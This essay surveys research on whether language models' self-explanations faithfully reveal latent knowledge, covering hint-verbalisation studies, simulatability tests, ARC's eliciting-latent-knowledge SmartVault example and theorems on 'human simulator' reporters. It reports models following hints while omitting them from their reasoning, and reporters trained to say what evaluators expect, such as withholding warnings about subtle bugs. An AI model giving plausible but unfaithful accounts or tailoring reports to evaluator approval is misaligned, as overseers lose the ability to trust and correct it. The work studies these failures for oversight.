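# Can training a model to explain itself expose what it knows? The limits of oversight by explanation

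## What a model knows but does not show, and the ways of getting at it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. To produce the reply, it performs a long calculation whose intermediate results no programmer wrote and no user sees. Much of the information in those results does not reach the reply. Latent information is what a model represents or uses internally but does not show in its output. For example, a model's internal state may reflect that a question looks like part of a test, or that an earlier line in the prompt gives away the solution, while the reply mentions neither.

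Developers, auditors, regulators and ordinary users all have reasons to find out what a model knows but does not show, since it can help them judge whether to trust an answer and how the model will behave elsewhere. An obvious way to find out is to ask the model to explain itself and, if its explanations are poor, to train it to give better ones. Whether this can work depends partly on what the explanations would have to describe accurately, so we need some account of how the model calculates its answers.

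### From text to activations to output

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, describe a model as a pipeline, x → h → y, from inputs through hidden representations to outputs. Most leading language models fill in the middle of that pipeline with a design known as the transformer. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer, components known as attention heads bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward block then transforms whatever has gathered there. Each component adds its result to the list and leaves the rest standing. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set this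 out as a running sum, which in simplified form reads:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a modest-sized model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million unlabeled numbers.

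After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final position has access to the whole prompt.

A model generates any later explanation of an answer the same way it generated the answer, one token at a time. No separate mechanism outputs a log of the earlier calculation. Attention heads at later positions can draw on the earlier activations, so the model could in principle base its explanation on how it produced the answer, but the architecture does not require it to.

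### What training by reward changes

What each component does depends on the model's weights, which are the adjustable strengths of the connections inside it. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large amount of text and other data. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and developers reward the desirable ones and penalise the rest.

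*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) reduces this last stage to a short loop: sample several answers to a question from the current model, check which are correct, and update the model to make correct answers more frequent. More generally, the training raises the expected value of a reward R(x, s, y), where x is the prompt, s the model's written reasoning and y its final answer. In the outcome-based methods that *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) describes, the reward depends only on whether y is correct, regardless of the reasoning. Process-based methods also score the individual reasoning steps, but they require much more expensive annotation.

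In all these versions, the evaluator (the person or system that assigns the score) sees only text. Training also changes the model's activations, but only as a side effect of changing the weights that produce them. Two internal calculations that lead to the same words get the same reward, so the reward does not favor either. This matters when the text is itself an explanation. Rewarding explanations makes high-scoring ones more common, and whether those are also true depends on what the evaluator can check.

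### An answer that follows a hint

Suppose we ask a model which planet has the shortest day and give it the options A, Jupiter; B, Saturn; C, Earth; and D, Mars. A line below the options reads "Hint: B". The model answers B. When we ask why, it writes that Saturn is a gas giant and rotates in under eleven hours, far faster than Earth or Mars. This is all true, but Jupiter rotates faster still, and the model answers A when we ask the same question without the hint.

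Researchers who study explanations often use this arrangement. Li and colleagues append such hints to multiple-choice questions, and *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) does the same with medical ones. *CRoS* (2026) uses only hints that suggest an incorrect answer, on questions that the model gets right without help, so that a switch to the incorrect answer is hard to attribute to ignorance. A hint towards the right answer would be less informative, because the model might have reached that answer anyway. Deleting the hint would then change nothing, even if the model had copied it when it was there. *CRoS* also poses open-ended questions, so the model is less likely to guess the hinted answer.

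We can ask at least three things about the Saturn answer: what the model represents, what caused the answer, and what the model would have answered without the hint. Rerunning the prompt without the hint answers only the third question, and may take several runs if the model samples its tokens at random. The change from B to A shows that the hint made a difference, but not whether the model treated it as evidence from a better-informed person, as an instruction, or as a pattern to complete. It also doesn't show whether the activations still encoded Jupiter's faster rotation while the model was producing "B". If they did, the model gave an answer that conflicted with what it represented. But the hint may instead have altered the calculation so early that the model never compared the two planets.

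The stated reason may still have contributed to the answer, because the hint could have strengthened the influence of facts that favour Saturn. The explanation would then give a real cause but omit the hint, which was the decisive one.

### Three kinds of truth

An explanation of the Saturn answer could make different kinds of claims. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) distinguishes truths about the input text, truths determined by the activation itself, and truths about the whole process that led to the output. "The prompt contains a line marking B" is a claim about the input. "At layer 20, the activation at the final position encodes that B is the marked option" is a claim about the activation. "The model answered B because of the hint" is a claim about the process, as would be any statement about what a model plans or intends.

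An activation, which is a list of numbers, is not a complete record of the text that produced it, so runs of a model on different prompts might arrive at the same activation. Here, an activation "settles" a claim only if the claim is true of every run that could produce that activation. For example, if a prompt with a hint and a prompt without one could both lead to the same activation, then the activation does not settle whether there was a hint, although anyone who has the prompt can easily check.

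An overseer can directly check only claims about the input, by reading it. Checking claims about an activation requires instruments, as does checking most claims about the process. One exception is the claim that the hint changed the answer, which an overseer can test from outside by deleting the hint and running the model again. But somebody has to suspect the hint first. A real prompt may run to thousands of words, any of which could have mattered, and some influences, such as a habit acquired in training, aren't in the prompt and so can't be deleted. A good explanation would be valuable because it would show the overseer where to look.

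Denamganaï also concludes that an overseer who has both the conversation and the model's activations can do better than one who has the conversation alone, but only on claims that the conversation does not already settle. A tool that reads activations and reports "the user is asking about planets" may be right every time and add nothing. Such a tool is useful for its claims about the activation and the process, which the overseer cannot look up. Researchers call this difficulty the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Most explanations mix claims about the prompt, the activation and the process, and a reader who has verified those about the prompt may be inclined to trust the rest as much.

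### Four sources of explanation

The most familiar source is the self-explanation, a model's statement of why it produced an output or what it represents, such as the sentence about gas giants.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the reasoning can contribute to the answer, unlike a justification written afterward. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning with the answer that the user reads because a hint may appear only in the reasoning.

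Trained readers of activations are language models that take an activation as input and produce text about it. Li and colleagues, for instance, train an explaining model to describe what a vector from the target model (the model being explained) represents. They insert the vector where the explaining model would normally receive the numbers for a word. Other readers answer free-form questions about an activation, or write a description from which a partner model tries to rebuild the activation.

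The remaining source is analysis with probes and interventions, which produces measurements that a person must interpret. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one chosen fact from a model's activations. To build one for the example, a researcher would collect activations from many prompts, some with a hint marking B and others with a hint marking another letter, train the classifier to tell the two groups apart, and test it on prompts it was not trained on. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form the classifier can extract.

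Even this conclusion needs a control, because a probe may memorise the task instead of reading the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses one proposed by Hewitt and Liang. They train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract that score from the score on the real labels. Belinkov's main reservation, which no such control addresses, is that the probe is trained separately from the model. Its accuracy shows that activations correlate with a property, but not that the model uses the property to produce its output.

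To find out about use, one has to change something. An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's input or activations, made to see what changes in its output. Deleting the hint is an intervention on the input. Activation patching is the corresponding operation inside the model: run it on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the same layer and position of the other, let the calculation continue from there, and compare the outputs. In the notation of Li and colleagues, with x as the original prompt and x′ as the alternative, the quantity of interest is the difference between

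M(x) and M(x; h(x) ← h(x′)),

where M is the model and the arrow marks the replacement of one activation by the other.

For the Saturn answer, the alternative prompt could read "Hint: A", which keeps the two prompts the same length. The researcher would then copy the activation at the letter's position, at some middle layer, from the A run into the B run. If the answer switches to A, the model's choice depends on what that activation carries. Copying from the B run into the A run tests whether the activation at that place is enough to change the answer from A to B. A copy made at the final position after the last layer would transfer the finished answer without showing where in the model the hint affected it.

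Interventions have their own weaknesses. Ferrando and colleagues note that replacing an activation with zeros or random noise can push a model into states it would not ordinarily enter. They also note that other components sometimes compensate for the change, which makes a component that normally matters look unimportant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that such tests establish an internal variable's role only for the behaviour and range of inputs tested, and that a different range may give a different result.

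### What "reliably accessible" requires

The question is whether overseers can reliably uncover a model's latent information by training the model to explain itself, requiring it to keep its reasoning readable, or translating its activations into words. They can do so only if the information is present in the model, the explanation contains it, and they can recognise it as true.

The activations behind the Saturn answer might encode the hint without encoding the fact that the hint determined the answer, because a calculation can depend on something without recording that it does. Even a perfectly honest report of the model's contents would then omit the fact the overseer cares about most, and only an intervention would reveal it.

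A model may have the information without reporting it, and training can encourage or discourage reporting. Rewarding a model for convincing subject-matter reasons gives it no incentive to mention the hint, while rewarding it for mentioning hints may lead it to mention them whether or not they had any effect.

This is why recognition is a separate requirement. An overseer with two accounts of the answer, one about Saturn's rotation and the other about the marked option, needs a way to tell which is correct, and can't judge by fluency because both are fluent. In the example, the researchers can check by rerunning the model without the hint, because they planted it and know what to remove. The overseer of a deployed model usually doesn't know what to remove, and for a claim about what the model intends, there may be nothing to remove.

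## When an explanation counts as faithful

The marked option decided the answer, but most readers would find the explanation about Saturn's rotation more convincing than the one about the mark. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A faithful explanation therefore matches what caused the output or, if it describes an activation, what the model represents there.

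An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which one component makes a decision and a second, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes a text to accompany it. The second component learns to imitate human explanations, but nothing ties its text to how the first component reached its decision. Plausibility makes matters worse if a judge reads such a text beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the text for the model's actual reasons.

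An explanation can also be faithful without being persuasive. If a model has learned from its training questions that the longest option is usually correct, and answers accordingly, "I chose C because it was the longest" would be faithful but would persuade no examiner. A copy of the model's weights is a more extreme example. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su et al., 2023) points out that it would allow perfect simulation of the model but give hardly any understanding of it.

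Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not score faithfulness by rating explanations. Anyone who could tell which explanation matched the model would already understand the model, so the ratings can only measure plausibility. An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. A tool could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the model when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's decision. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something and observe what the model does.

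### Three tests

A counterfactual test removes or alters the factor that an explanation names and checks whether the output changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that describes an employee in a few lines and asks whether she is likely to leave her company soon. If a model predicts that she will leave and gives her low salary as the reason, we can raise the salary, keep the rest of the profile the same, and ask again.

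If the answer changes, the salary mattered, though other things may have mattered too. If the answer stays the same, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have had two sufficient reasons and we removed only one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. The test also doesn't work for a reason such as Saturn's speed of rotation, because no edit to the question can remove it.

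A simulatability test measures how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. A person or another language model guesses the model's answers with and without the explanation, and the researcher compares the two success rates. Mills and colleagues reason that a fully faithful and complete explanation would make accurate prediction possible, so an explanation that fails to help must be unfaithful or incomplete.

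Successful prediction is weaker evidence. A calculus lecture would help someone predict the answers of a model that usually gets calculus questions right, even if the lecturer knew nothing about the model. Mills and colleagues therefore use only questions without an objectively right answer. The new inputs must also stay close to the original one. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model judges a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Predicting whether the model will judge a pea to be as heavy as a dollar bill requires knowing its estimate of the bill's weight, which an explanation of the first judgment need not include.

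In a verbalisation test, the researcher adds a factor to the question and, if it changes the model's answer, checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, illustrate this with a question about whether Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, wanted to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose a model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the researcher inserts the word "secretly". Because that word changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. The test catches an explanation that leaves out a factor that mattered, provided the researcher planted it. A counterfactual test can catch a different error, in which the explanation names a factor that did not matter.

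### A verbalisation score, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. We put 100 questions to a model twice, once plain and once with a hint towards a wrong option. The hint changes 40 answers to the hinted option, and in 10 of those 40 cases the explanation mentions the hint. The usual score is a fraction:

changed answers whose explanation mentions the hint ÷ all changed answers = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%

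*CRoS* calculates its score in this way and leaves it to a second language model to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

The 60 questions on which the hint changed nothing do not enter the score, although the overseer has to read those explanations as well. Here are three models that treat them differently:

| Model | Mentions among 40 changed answers | Mentions among 60 unchanged answers | Verbalisation score | Correlation of mention with influence |
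|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mentions the hint only where it mattered | 10 | 0 | 25% | 0.41 |
| B, mentions it regardless of whether it mattered | 10 | 15 | 25% | 0 |
| C, mentions it every time | 40 | 60 | 100% | 0 |

Models A and B get the same score, but the hint changed the answer every time model A mentioned it and in only 10 of the 25 cases where model B did. An overseer would have guessed that same 40% rate without reading the explanations. Model C could earn its perfect score by adding the same sentence about the hint to every explanation.

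Cheah and colleagues, who train models to raise such scores, therefore consider all four combinations of influential or not and mentioned or not. Across a dataset, they measure the correlation between influence and mention. For model A, this is

(10 × 60 − 30 × 0) ÷ √(40 × 60 × 10 × 90) ≈ 0.41

For model C, the formula has no value because the mentions never vary, and Cheah and colleagues treat such cases as zero.

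The correlation still concerns a single factor. Barez and colleagues note that a model may mention every hint and still include steps that played no causal role, or omit other factors that did. The count of changed answers can also be wrong. If the model samples its tokens at random, perhaps 5 of the 40 answers would have changed on a second run even without the hint, and the explanations for those answers would be right to omit it.

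### How often models mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test prominent in 2023. Barez and colleagues describe one version, in which Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. The chat models GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but their reasoning never mentioned it. When the pattern pointed to a wrong option, the models argued for that option in detail. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

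Reasoning models might explain themselves more faithfully because they do more of their work in text. Developers train them by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Chen and colleagues tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so an explanation's length doesn't show that it is complete.

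Newer open-weight models score higher on a similar test. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. Hints given in words moved a model from its first answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases, and the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 69.7% of these. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted almost none of the difference.

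The difference between 25% and 70% does not show that models improved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in Young's, while Chua and Evans, whose result Barez and colleagues report, put it at 59%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and that the developer may have updated the model in between. So a score depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. Chua and Evans's comparison of two models within one study is more informative. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training, mentioned the hints only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1.

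Young scored the same 10,276 cases with two judging procedures. The first counted reasoning as acknowledging the hint if it matched a list of telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The second asked a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The overall acknowledgment rate was 82.6% under the first procedure and 69.7% under the second. For hints that quoted a professor's opinion, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. A likely reason is that models often mentioned the professor and then presented the conclusion as their own. Whether such a mention counts as acknowledgment depends on what the overseer needs to know.

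How often models acknowledged a hint also depended heavily on the kind of hint. On the stricter judgment, when a hint changed their answer, models acknowledged it in 79.4% of cases if it was a supposedly leaked answer key, but in only 35.5% if it was a reminder of what they had supposedly answered before. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Real prompts contain opinions and earlier answers far more often than leaked answer keys, so an average over all hint types may overstate how much a model acknowledges in ordinary use.

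These rates are all for the reasoning text, which users often do not see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* compares the reasoning and final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint changed the outcome, using keywords to detect mentions. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. An overseer who could read the reasoning would therefore have seen a reference to the hint in most cases, while a user who saw only the answer would have seen one in about a third. But a reference to a hint is not always an admission that it mattered, as Young's two judges show. Neither study counts how often models mention hints that had no effect.

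### Whether explanations help to predict a model

The earlier evidence on prediction was discouraging. Mills and colleagues built a benchmark of yes/no questions on 12 safety-related topics, such as moral dilemmas and power seeking. Each question came from a template, a short scenario with five gaps and 15 possible phrases for each gap. They reserved some phrases for the test so that a predictor could not succeed merely by interpolating between known cases. For each test question, they gave the predictor, GPT-4, ten similar questions with the studied model's answers and, in the main condition, an explanation of each answer.

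Mills and colleagues tried four explanation methods on two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The methods were the model's own step-by-step explanation of its answer, contrasting examples, and two ways of marking influential words. Averaged over all topics, none of the four improved GPT-4's predictions compared with giving it the questions and answers alone. GPT-4's predictions did improve when they gave it explanations they knew to be true, so it was able to use explanations.

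Mayne and colleagues obtained a better result in 2026 with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their questions came from real datasets about, for instance, heart disease, income and staff turnover, together with moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one group of pedestrians or another. A model answered a question and explained itself. Five predictor models then guessed its answer to a neighbouring case, which in the tabular datasets differed in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues score the explanations by the share of possible improvement that they deliver:

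(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. In the experiment, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the highest-scoring models, explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger.

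Differences in both the models and the tests may explain the contrast with the older benchmark. Mayne and colleagues found gains for every model they tried, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than either model Mills and colleagues used. The small model was newer, so better training may still account for part of the gain. But predicting the answer for the next patient, who differs in one or two features, is probably also easier than predicting answers to scenarios with unfamiliar elements.

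Some explanations were misleading. In 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The principle sounded reasonable but wrongly predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay on course again. The swerve was predictable from the sex of the pedestrians, which the explanation had set aside.

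These results are consistent with the low verbalisation scores. The neighbouring cases varied in features such as a patient's age or cholesterol, and a model that accurately describes how it uses these may still omit a professor's opinion when there is one. An overseer therefore has some reason to read a model's explanations to learn how it treats ordinary patients, but the prediction results offer little reassurance about influences that nobody has thought of.

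### Whether an omission makes an explanation false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation should not be called unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. A transformer's calculation runs through many components at once, so any explanation a few sentences long has to leave some of it out. An explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete but accurate. On their own small models, the verbalisation test classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful, and they set out to show that many of these reflected how the model reached its answer.

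They first replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it, and this happened in up to 60% of the supposedly unfaithful cases for one model and type of hint. They then separated two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Write x for the plain question and x_h for the hinted one, c and c_h for the reasoning that the model wrote for each, and p for the probability it gives to the hinted answer. The effects are

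direct: p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect: p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Researchers measure a hint's direct effect on the answer by adding the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by leaving the hint out and pasting in the reasoning the model wrote with it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all the small models and tasks, even though the pasted reasoning did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer, rather than only justifying it afterward.

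But this shows only that the reasoning helped to cause the answer, and an overseer also needs to know what caused the reasoning. A one-sided argument for Saturn would make a model more likely to answer Saturn if we pasted it under the plain question, but someone reading the argument wouldn't learn that there had been a hint.

For their other evidence, Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one out of a given number would mention the hint. With the professor hint, the chance approached 90% in 16 attempts for one of their models, which they take as a sign that the model has the information and usually leaves it out when compressing its reasoning. But an overseer normally reads one explanation, and a model that mentions the hint in only one out of ten would still reach 81% in 16 attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). For hints placed in metadata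 or marked with black squares, more attempts hardly helped the small models. The automated judge used to detect mentions was also weak. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were genuine, and it missed 69% of those that existed. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots test on cases without any hint-related words and reached the same conclusion, but the resampling figures depend on that judge.

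Barez and colleagues ask that an explanation identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate to one another, though they accept that it need not describe every internal step. An explanation that omits a hint that changed the answer fails this standard, even if everything else in it is correct. They discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar training cases and then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use the justification to check this diagnosis, but it would not warn her that the model may misdiagnose the next patient if he resembles the training cases only superficially.

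So an explanation can omit the hint without being false, but the omission is still a problem for oversight. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed giving up the yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will fail somewhere. They would instead ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use. To be faithful enough for oversight, an explanation has to include whatever would have changed the decision.

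The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often lack access to the processes behind their own judgments, and that the reasons they report can miss what influenced them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw the same parallel between human introspection and the explanations that language models produce. Barez and colleagues still think that models should meet a higher standard than people. In critical matters, we can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but people often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. Training can also teach a model, by accident or design, to keep its objectives out of its reasoning. And researchers can test a model's explanation against its activations, which they can inspect more freely than anyone can inspect a person's brain.

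## Honest reports and reports that satisfy the evaluator

Tests of faithfulness can expose a bad explanation after a model has given it. Developers would rather train the model to report honestly, and the obvious way is to reward accurate reports. But evaluators can only reward reports that look accurate to them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use a thought experiment about a diamond to show what could go wrong. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making powerful AI systems do what people intend.

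### The diamond in the vault

A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and mechanical devices. They are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's central component is a model called the predictor. Given the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts the footage the camera would record if the system took those actions. The system runs the predictor on many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people, with the diamond still on its pedestal.

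Suppose that one sequence lets a thief take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the undisturbed room. The predicted footage would show nothing wrong. But to predict it correctly, the predictor had to account for the screen, so its activations must somehow reflect the tampering. The owner could reject the plan without understanding it, given an honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

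Christiano and colleagues propose to get that answer from a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in words. People can train the reporter by rewarding correct answers in cases they fully understand, such as when a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when the AI's plan is too sophisticated for them to follow.

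This training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents as true. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks up the points above the pedestal, finds no diamond, and answers "no". But the same training could produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and gives that as its answer, so it answers "yes" when the thief puts up the screen.

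In every training case, people can tell what happened, so their beliefs are true. Both reporters therefore answer every question correctly and earn the same reward. Training could plausibly produce the human simulator, because people labeled the data by looking at footage and forming a belief, and the human simulator copies that process accurately. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

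### Two attempted repairs

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the method would produce a human simulator. They want a method that works no matter how training shapes the model, so one coherent counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, even if it is unlikely.

One proposal is to penalise complex reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the whole scene, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. Training would then minimise

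error on the training questions + λ × complexity of the reporter,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters have the same error, so the simpler one wins.

The breaker replies that the dictionary may be more complex than a simulation of a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that simulating a person takes 100 units of complexity. If the predictor represents the room in terms of objects, the dictionary might need only 20 units, so the direct translator gets the smaller penalty. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, the dictionary has to define "diamond", "pedestal" and "on" in terms of atoms, which might take 300 units. The complexity of simulating a person stays at 100 however large the predictor becomes. The penalty could therefore work on small predictors and fail on larger ones, whose plans people are least able to check.

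Another proposal rewards answers that vary with the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which review 197 proposals from a competition on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), explain the idea with two worlds that produce identical footage. The diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator uses only the footage, so it has to give the same answer in both worlds, while a direct translator gives different answers. Rewarding variation should therefore favour the direct translator.

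But a reporter can earn the reward for variation without making its answers more informative. It can use the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider compatible with the footage. If a person would give theft a 10% chance, this reporter answers "stolen" for about 10% of activations, whether or not anyone stole the diamond.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it probably would. The Alignment Research Center's post on further proposals, such as hidden extra sensors, claims only that the failures it describes are possible, without estimating their probability. Some ideas were also harder to refute than others. A penalty on computation time might favour the direct translator, because it can reuse the predictor's work while the human simulator has to reason through the scene again. Christiano and colleagues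 could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would make this work. Christiano put the chance that a solution to the worst case exists at about 50%.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the thought experiment by describing training as a diagram of variables joined by arrows that represent direct influences. Y is the fact in question, D the model's answer, E the evaluator's verdict and U the reward. When the evaluator cannot observe Y, no arrow runs from Y to U, so the fact can affect the reward only through traces of it that the evaluator can see.

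In this framework, an answer is truthful if it matches the world, so D = y is truthful when Y = y. An answer is honest if it reports what the model itself considers most probable. Writing o for what the model observes and Pr_A for the probabilities it assigns, D = y is honest when

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to call offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and he follows them when they are wrong, his decision is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but he errs because he misunderstands the situation, not because he lacks information.

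Neither problem affects a sufficiently capable model whose observations settle the question. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, such a model's best guesses are always true. Its honest answers are then exactly its truthful ones, so rewarding truth also rewards honesty. Even a less capable model does best by giving its best guess when an infallible checker rewards correct answers, so training encourages honesty on questions that the evaluator can check.

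Economists have long known how to pay people for honest forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximises her expected payment by stating the probabilities she really believes. But somebody has to find out what happened before paying her. Friedl and colleagues want a model that stays honest when nobody will check its answer or reward it, as is usual once people are using the model. Whether it stays honest then depends on how its behaviour generalises from training.

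### What the theorems prove

The two theorems relevant here concern "robustly capable" models, meaning models whose answers earn the highest possible expected reward in all the situations considered. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise.

Under Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is dishonest, because the highest reward goes to the answer the evaluator will approve. A mistake is learnable if the model can predict from what it observes that the evaluator will get the question wrong. Random mistakes aren't learnable, so if an evaluator mislabels 5% of items at random, the true label is still the best guess for every item. But if she approves everything with a certain kind of flaw, a capable model can learn to expect it.

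Theorem 5.2 deals with the more favourable case, in which the labels are perfect. Its premises are:

- The reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes during training.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some situation outside training.
- The training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable models.

The conclusion is that training may produce a human simulator instead of an honest model. (Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human.)

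The proof compares two goals that a model might acquire: giving the true answer and giving the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator is always right during training, so the same answers achieve both goals. A model that pursues her approval is therefore among the best performers in training, and an indifferent strategy may output any of them. In the situation where she is wrong, the two goals require different answers.

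The argument depends mainly on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Once we grant indifference, and grant that the human simulator is one of the top scorers, it follows almost immediately that honesty is not guaranteed. This does not establish how often a human simulator would emerge, which could be once in a million training runs or nearly every time.

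The abstract states that no training strategy based on feedback and dependent only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. This claim is broader than the theorem, which does not cover behaviour-only strategies that developers know to favour honest models.

### Code review, worked through

Friedl and colleagues apply this to a model that learns from a human engineer to judge whether code is correct. The numbers here are invented. In training, the engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code without error, of which 600 are correct and 400 contain bugs she can find. An honest reporter that is good at finding bugs and a human simulator both score 1,000 out of 1,000.

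After training, the model receives another 1,000 pieces of code, and 60 of them contain bugs too subtle for the engineer:

| Code | Number | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | correct | correct | correct |
| Bug she can find | 240 | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| Bug she would miss | 60 | faulty | correct | correct |

The human simulator is still right 94% of the time, but about 8% of the 760 pieces of code it approves are faulty. It catches none of the 60 bugs that the engineer needed help to find, because she would have approved that code anyway.

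If she marks the answers herself, the human simulator scores 1,000 and the honest reporter only 940, because she mistakes its 60 correct warnings for false alarms. If the developers continue training on her marks and the model can predict which bugs she misses, Theorem 5.1 applies, and the training rewards the model for withholding those warnings.

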